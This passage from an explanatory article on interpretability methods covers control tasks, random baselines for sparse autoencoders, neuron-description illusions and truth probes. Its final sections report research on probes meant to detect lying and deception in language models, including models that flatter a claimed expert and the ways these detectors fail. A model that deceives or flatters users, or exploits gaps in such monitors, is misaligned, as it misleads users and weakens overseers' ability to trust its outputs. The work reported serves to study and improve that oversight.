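| Random blocks with trained embeddings | What training stored about each word on its own | The embeddings are enough | Training helped, but the network doesn't use the concept |
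| Random rotation of the activations | All the information in the layer | The neuron is no better than an arbitrary direction | The neuron responds to something related to the concept |
| Control task | The trained network and one fixed label per word | The probe has memorised a label for each word | The network carries the information but doesn't use it |

The random BERT would easily pass a test against shuffled labels, because film reviewers use different words for good and bad films. Méloux and colleagues also list rotation, which is useful for testing claims about neurons but not ordinary linear probes. Rotating the activations and the probe's weights together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the probe's score stays the same. A single neuron's score can change, because after the rotation its position in the activation vector holds a mixture of many neurons.

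None of these null models tests whether the network uses the concept. Testing that requires an intervention, which needs its own null, usually a random direction of the same size.

### Control tasks

Testing the same method on a network with random weights shows how much of a result depends on the network's training. Some of the result may also come from what the probe has learned by itself, since a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can memorise almost any set of labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore measured how well probes learn meaningless labels.

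Their main task was to assign one of 45 grammatical tags to each word, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. ELMo had no reason to encode these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This is a property of the probe, unlike the selectivity of a neuron that responds to one concept and little else.)

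A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second did nearly as well with random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger version did slightly better with random labels than with real ones.

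Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions whether the control task is a fair comparison, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control. The best strategy for the control is to memorize each word's tag, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the tags have meaning.

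*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where control tasks and random networks led to opposite conclusions. Its new kind of probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison. It looked like the most selective when the comparison used random networks. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the probe alone learns the control task's random tags. If that were true, the probe should learn them equally well from any network's activations. But a trained network may make words easier to recognise, in which case the control score partly measures the network too.

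A better control tests a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation comes. One control shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position, so a probe trained on them can learn only how often each position succeeds. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for the sentiment direction, which might only detect emotive words, would shuffle labels among reviews that contain the same emotive words.

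### Picking the best of thousands

Probes combine many neurons, but claims about a single neuron usually start with a search through all of them. Suppose none of the 4,096 neurons in a layer has anything to do with sentiment, so using any one of them to label 100 reviews as positive or negative amounts to guessing. On average, a neuron's labels will be right for 50 reviews, with a standard deviation of 5. If the guesses are independent across neurons, the best neuron's labels will typically be right for about 68.

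That score is unsurprising in a search of 4,096 neurons, although it looks convincing by itself. The probability that a given neuron gets at least 68 right by chance is about 0.0002, so we would expect about 0.8 neurons in the search to do so. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they picked the brain locations that correlated most strongly with some behaviour and then reported the correlation from the same data. Méloux and colleagues count such "non-independent analyses" among the causes of inflated findings in brain imaging.

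Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the neuron on one set of reviews and reporting its score on another. The neuron in the example that scored well by chance would then score about 50 out of 100. The same rule applies to choosing a layer, a token position or a method. The two sets also have to be properly separate. If both contain reviews of the same film, a neuron that responds to the lead actor's name could score well on both.

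Testing on new data removes the inflation from searching, but the comparison with a random network is still necessary. A neuron in a random network may respond to "great" and "wonderful" because of the weights it happened to get, and it will respond to them in the new reviews too. To find out whether training matters, the researcher has to search each random copy for its best neuron and score that neuron on the new reviews.

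### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs make both problems worse because they offer tens of thousands of directions, too many to check by hand. Researchers usually automate the checking. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

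Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score reflects what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each, then scored 100 features per SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

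In their most revealing comparison, they kept the trained network but replaced each input word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, far below those of a random network with consistent word embeddings. This suggests that the score depends heavily on recognising words.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between the features of trained and random models that the interpretability score did not reflect. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over distinct tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

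The SAE measures also depended on how the weights were randomised. Heap and colleagues tested Pythia's own weights from before training, as well as random weights drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones. The matched weights gave results closer to the trained model's. A researcher who compares a trained model only with its starting weights may therefore mistake the effects of weight scale for effects of training.

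Two earlier studies did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Other researchers found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

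Defenders of SAEs mostly blame the scoring. A reply in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that "activates on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to apply, so single-token features get high scores. It also cites the check on random weights by Bricken and colleagues, who found many features for single tokens such as "file" and could make little sense of the rest.

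This is a good explanation of the result, and the measurements of token spread support it. Even with this explanation, a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise reports high scores for features from a random GPT-2, although those features did not recur when the SAE's seed changed.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

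Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions it adds up to rebuild the activation. In one baseline, they fixed the directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so random combinations of neurons determined when features were active. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

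These results are for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model from Google. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature for a concept identifies it, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
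|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAEs. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines, each the best on its measure. This is another case of selecting the best results, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. In tests across three layers in two models, trained SAEs explained significantly more variation than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per version, some of the remaining comparisons may have been too imprecise to detect a real difference.

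The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept's direction falling within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a direction can be useful without matching the concept that closely. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a concept's direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the highest reachable cosine from 0.6 to about 0.31, probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68.

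The random encoder is the cleanest null for claims that a feature responds to a concept, because training adjusts only the threshold at which each feature becomes active. Roughly 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training helps, but searching tens of thousands of random features will still turn up some with plausible descriptions. The frozen versions, for example, produced features for "terms related to measurements and quantities" and for words about kindness.

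Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the evidence supports that reading.

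The useful comparison for a single feature is with the best feature that an equally large search finds in a random network or a frozen SAE. Testing a feature labelled "favourable opinion" on negated phrases such as "not great" can then help show whether it responds to more than single words.

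## Testing a neuron's description on several datasets

Researchers usually describe a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly in one collection of texts. Using another collection can lead to a completely different description. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this with neuron 221 in BERT's final layer.

The questions from the website Quora that most activated this neuron asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so it looked like a neuron for song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset suggested a clear description of the neuron, but the three descriptions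 were unrelated.

### A blind test with random directions

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a separate sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. For each sentence, they took the activations at a marker BERT places at the start of its input. Researchers often use these activations as a summary of the sentence.

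Annotators then judged whether the sentences in each set of ten had something in common, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. A set contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, or ten picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set.

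| Sentences shown | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

Shi and colleagues point out that the paper reports no confidence intervals. The intervals in the table come from applying Wilson's formula, a standard method, to the paper's counts. They are wide enough that a moderate difference between neurons and random directions could go undetected, but both clearly differ from random sentences.

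Most of the patterns the annotators saw were therefore real. But a random list of weights produced patterns about as often as a neuron did, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything in particular. The patterns also changed with the corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

### Where the patterns come from

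Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT's activations. The corpora occupy separate regions of the activation space, so a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together.

| Sentences | Activation | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, songs | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 |
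| Quora, cooking | (1, 5) | 1 | 5 |
| Wikipedia, dated events | (3, −4) | 3 | −4 |
| Wikipedia, geography | (1, −5) | 1 | −5 |

The direction (1, 0) is the first neuron. Its top Quora sentences are about songs and its top Wikipedia sentences are about dated events. Both groups score 3, although they are far apart. The second neuron's top Quora sentences are about cooking. A random direction such as (0.6, −0.8) also has one group that scores highest in each corpus, so it looks just as meaningful.

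Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A **global** concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever the starting point.
- A **dataset-level** concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A **local** concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

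The claim that a neuron encodes a concept normally means that it does so across datasets, but its top sentences from a single corpus can look the same whether or not it does. Probes trained on one dataset can fail on another for a similar reason.

BERT seems to have some global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four corpora into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. In any single corpus, the counts rose or fell steadily across the fifths for between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora, but random orderings would agree this well for about one pair in 100 million. The tokens with the most trends shared by all four corpora included quotation marks, "can" and "is", which have more to do with grammar and style than with topics like songs.

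The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 10% of sentences farthest from the rest, so a few strange sentences don't seem to cause the whole effect. Before the removal, the most distant 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top-ten places.

Top examples have other weaknesses that a larger corpus would not fix. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share one that the neuron doesn't encode. If a neuron responds to ten concepts, its top ten sentences could contain one example of each and show no pattern. The list also leaves out weaker activations and every sentence that contains the concept but doesn't activate the neuron.

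The top examples also fall far short of the neuron's maximum activation. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for artificial inputs that would activate 924 of BERT's neurons as strongly as possible. The best real word reached only about 3% of the artificial input's activation. This is weaker evidence against word-based descriptions than it seems, because the artificial inputs were unlike any word and would never appear in ordinary text.

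### Precision and recall

A description such as "song titles" implies that the neuron fires when the concept is present, and only then. **Precision** is how often the concept is present when the neuron fires, and **recall** is how often the neuron fires when the concept is present. Both depend on the threshold for "fires", which researchers should fix in advance. With invented counts for a neuron like 221, the calculation might look like this.

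| | Quora | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sentences about a song | 100 | 50 |
| Sentences on which the neuron fires | 90 | 120 |
| Sentences about a song on which it fires | 81 | 6 |
| Precision | 81/90 = 0.90 | 6/120 = 0.05 |
| Recall | 81/100 = 0.81 | 6/50 = 0.12 |

The description is good on Quora and nearly useless on Wikipedia. Pooling the two corpora gives a precision of 87/210, or 0.41, which does not represent the precision on either corpus.

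Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. Suppose a researcher tests the Wikipedia neuron on 1,000 sentences about songs and 1,000 others. At the rates in the table, it fires on 120 of the first group and about 11 of the second, so its precision rises from 0.05 to about 0.91. The neuron is no better at detecting songs, and its recall is still 0.12, so a researcher who uses a balanced test set needs to report both precision and recall.

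Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show with six pictures why neither number is enough alone. The pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires for the dogs and the cat. The correct description, "pet", has perfect precision and recall. "Animal" also has perfect precision, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its recall is only 0.5. "Dog" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.67. Precision alone therefore can't rule out a description that is too broad, and recall alone can't rule out one that is too narrow. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires.)

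### Explanations written by GPT-4

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced the automated scoring that later became standard for SAE features. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and then used them to predict the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations across the tokens of ten texts, five from among those that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random.

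Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. To measure recall, they had another language model write sentences containing the concept and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text fitted the explanation.

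With the terms defined as above, average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50. (Huang and colleagues also swap the two labels.) For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but fired on one about Philadelphia. The explanations still had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

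GPT-4's own scores didn't predict which of the 300 explanations would do well (the correlation was −0.1), perhaps partly because all 300 had similar scores. But Huang and colleagues also show how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", five random texts have a 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, chance of including it. The scoring will therefore almost always miss the mistake, whereas a test that deliberately includes both years will find it.

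Many explanations were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in the full GPT-4 dataset contain the words "related to". For example, "pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or only pizza toppings, so an author could defend it against most failed tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods on neurons with known concepts. They corrupted the concept labels, either by removing half of them at random or by adding as many false ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases, but only 5 of the methods passed. Correlation passed when the test inputs were a random sample. When half the inputs were instead the ones that activated the neuron most, as in the method of Bills et al., adding false labels lowered the score for only 60% of neurons. Choosing inputs this way therefore makes it hard to notice when a description is too broad.

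### Writing new texts to test recall

Since 2023, much of this work has moved from neurons to SAE features. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the recall of features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B without using descriptions. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new ones also activated it.

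Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts resembled the features' known examples, Tian and colleagues mixed texts that had not activated a feature with texts that had, and asked people to compare each with that feature's examples. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had not activated the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of those that had.

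About 94% of the highly rated features therefore passed the halfway mark, which is encouraging. But Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept only 2,061, excluding those that fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened text. The 94% figure may not hold for features that fire rarely or depend on long contexts.

New texts can also reveal what is wrong with a description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labelled "belt". Natural texts that activated it contained the word, so the label looked right, but newly written sentences about belts did not activate it. The feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar error, in which a feature that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles had the published description "third-person singular verbs".

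This kind of test can pass a description that is too narrow, which is the opposite weakness to looking at top examples. If a neuron responds to all pets but is described as "dog", every new sentence about dogs will activate it and the description will pass. Researchers also need to sample texts that activate the neuron, weakly as well as strongly, and check how many fit the description.

### How stable are the automatic scores?

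van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, brought the question of multiple corpora up to date. They scored roughly 250 SAE features from each of two language models, using general web text from two collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code. They then measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score when the corpus changed. Across four scoring methods and both models, the share was between 0.02 and 0.41.

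Some variation between datasets is legitimate, because a feature for computer code should score worse on Wikipedia. That can't easily explain the differences between the Pile and C4. With the scoring method of Bills et al., the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped *less* than random choices would. Even a new random sample of examples from the same corpus reordered the features almost completely. Average scores hid much of this instability. With one of the four scoring methods, for example, one model's average stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora. A researcher who picks the ten highest-scoring features for further study may therefore be choosing largely by luck.

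Random samples can also miss the tokens that activate rare features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If it fires on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 100 tokens has only about a 1% chance of including one that activates it. A sample without one provides no evidence about either meaning. Zhang and Wang also found that the features accounting for the most activation in an SAE tend to be less interpretable than the rest, so a simple average over features overstates the SAE's interpretability.

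Test questions can often be answered without the description they are meant to test. In a common method called fuzzing, a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit a feature's description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of this test for 500 GPT-2 features. The language models had an accuracy of 0.838, where chance is 0.5. A rule that ignored the description and only counted the marks had an accuracy of 0.969.

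The rule works because the software that builds the test puts more marks on the wrong examples (3.6 on average) than on the right ones (1.9). Chen's rule had an advantage because it was given the number of marks on the wrong examples. But in a preregistered test on 500 new features, a version without that information still scored higher than the language models, 0.902 to 0.844.

An accuracy of 0.838 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, though this doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the test so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, barely changed. Chen also found no proof that such clues alter the ranking of features, but this is weak reassurance because the ranking test did not detect an artificial clue in any of the 200 trials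 that included one.

Chen's results also show that automatic descriptions contain information about when features fire, though it is far from complete. A commercial model predicted features' activations on ordinary text cut at random points. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the correct description, and 0.013 when it used another feature's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019.

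Swapping descriptions in this way takes little effort and would suit almost any study. If a neuron was described as "favourable opinion" based on film reviews, a researcher could keep that wording unchanged and measure precision and recall separately on restaurant reviews, news and fiction. Repeating these measurements with a swapped description and with a random direction would show how much of the result is specific to that neuron.

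## Testing a probe direction on shifted data: truth and deception

A probe, like a description of a neuron, can do well on one dataset and badly on another. It learns to use anything in the activations that correlates with the labels, whether or not that is the intended concept. The best-studied case is the search for a "truth direction", on which true statements score higher than false ones and which might reveal when a model's output contradicts its own information. Researchers have proposed several such directions since 2022, but tests on new kinds of statements showed that many partly tracked something other than truth.

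### Learning truth without labels

People who label statements make mistakes, and a probe trained on their labels may learn the mistakes too. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply read off the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

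(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also seemed to transfer, since probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, including questions about news topics and common sense.

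Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a much simpler change to the data, adding the word "not". They first rebuilt an earlier kind of probe, trained with labels, on Meta's LLaMA 30B. After training on topics such as animals and inventions, the probe classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the scientific facts without negation and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

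A score well below 50% suggests that the probe learned a rule whose correlation with truth reverses when statements are negated. Four statements about Paris show how this can happen.

| Statement | True? | Affirmed? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | No |
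| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, a statement is true exactly when the city and country belong together, so a probe trained on affirmed statements could have learned either property. In the last two rows, a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together.

CCS failed differently, by learning whether a statement is affirmed or negated (its polarity). When Levinstein and Herrmann paired statements with their negations, the probe's accuracy was 50–57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because researchers choose the better of the two ways to label the probe's output. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmed statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. A probe that tracks polarity satisfies both terms of the formula almost perfectly.

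That result is weaker evidence against the original CCS than it looks. The probe behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, whereas Burns and colleagues used linear probes. After subtracting each group's average, a linear probe gives both groups the same average score, so it could not have separated them this way.

But the problem doesn't depend on negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it does not, and set p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities sum to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the total penalty is zero.

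The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and in many of the 50 runs the CCS probe identified the added word perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still classify sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

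Other people's opinions are a more realistic test than "Banana" at the end of a prompt, because real datasets contain them. When the prompt described Alice as an expert and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative" at random, CCS predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, example answers showed that Alice always gets questions about companies wrong. Almost half of the CCS runs then predicted her wrong answers on companies, although the runs differed only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the first version the probe may only detect whether two words in the prompt match, but in either case it had not found the model's knowledge.

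### Why negation breaks a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labeled data and tested transfer more systematically, on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, and found that training probes on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. In the two larger models, probes trained on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller" counterparts scored over 95% on statements about what Spanish words mean.

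Marks and Tegmark also considered whether their probes had learned which text is *likely*. For affirmed statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the text. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, so likelihood alone can't explain the truth probes' good results there. The 95% figure is less informative because it comes from affirmed Spanish translations, where the correlation is 0.95 and a likelihood probe also does well.

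*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failures on negation with two directions instead of one. On the first, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". On the second, true statements score higher than false ones if affirmative and lower if negated, as in the last column of the Paris table.

Suppose the second direction is twice as strong as the first. With invented numbers, the activations are then (1, 2) for a true affirmed statement, (−1, −2) for a false affirmed one, (1, −2) for a true negated one and (−1, 2) for a false negated one. Subtracting the false average from the true average for affirmed statements gives the probe (2, 4). It scores true negated statements 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and false ones 6, so it misclassifies every negated statement. If the second direction is only half as strong as the first, the probe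 is (2, 1), which scores true negated statements 1.5 and false ones −1.5 and so classifies them all correctly. Training on all four types gives (2, 0), which works at either strength. This would explain why opposites helped Marks and Tegmark.

The resulting classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. According to an Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, it reached 95% on 52 scenarios in which the model itself lied or answered honestly, compared with 79% for an ordinary labelled probe and 73% for CCS. A reader there asked whether the general direction might combine several features and fail on, say, French text. The reply was that the tests so far could not rule this out.

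### Newer tests of truth directions

Those results come from models that are now several generations old, and later results differ. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmed statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. (Chance is 0.5, and 0 is an exactly reversed ranking.) By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

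The invented numbers above show why. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the computation. Layer choice can't explain every failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated facts at all three of the late layers they tested (52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA's 60).

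*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe succeeds on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, and compares increasingly capable Llama models. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe at 0.55 would pass even though it would be useless as a detector.

Poulis and colleagues also tested shifts other than negation, including statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations did contain the answer, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. Sentence length may contribute to the difference, since longer lists make longer sentences. Putting "Is the following correct?" before statements about simple facts also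 changed the direction, giving probes almost perpendicular to those trained without the question.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports transfer failures between question-answering tasks in three models and concludes that there is no single truth signal. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this conclusion is too strong, because a general direction may exist even if training on one task doesn't find it. In Llama 3.3 70B, their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

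In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Transfer to this kind of lie was better before the model's chat training (0.74) than after it (0.62). In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A perfect detector of factual truth would score 0 on that dataset, so a low score there is partly due to how they defined a lie.

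A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. This shows that one direction can separate true from false in every dataset, but not that the model has a single representation of truth. If truth in geography lies along (1, 0) and truth in ethics along (0, 1), the probe (1, 1) can work for both. Testing whether a joint probe generalises requires leaving one kind of truth out of the training data and testing the probe on that kind.

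### Deception probes

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception is broader, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes that were not limited to direct lies. A later evaluation found that these probes can fail to generalise. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report this finding in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, their own study of eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception.

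They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half honest and half given while the models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a character's false statements as lies because the model's default persona contradicts them. This nearly reverses the rule Ying and colleagues used for the dishonest persona. The same probe can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so anyone who claims that a probe detects lying has to state which definition they are using.

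In the basic dataset, a probe could succeed just by detecting the character's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the honest answers after the flat-earther prompt, so that both kinds of answer had the same instructions. Many of the probes then failed. To find out why, the researchers built three datasets in which truth and a rival feature point in opposite directions:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt describes a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers and gives examples, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
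- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately holds a false belief but has no instruction to express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. This is encouraging, but the same team designed the probe and the tests, and the tests cover only the rival features the team thought of.

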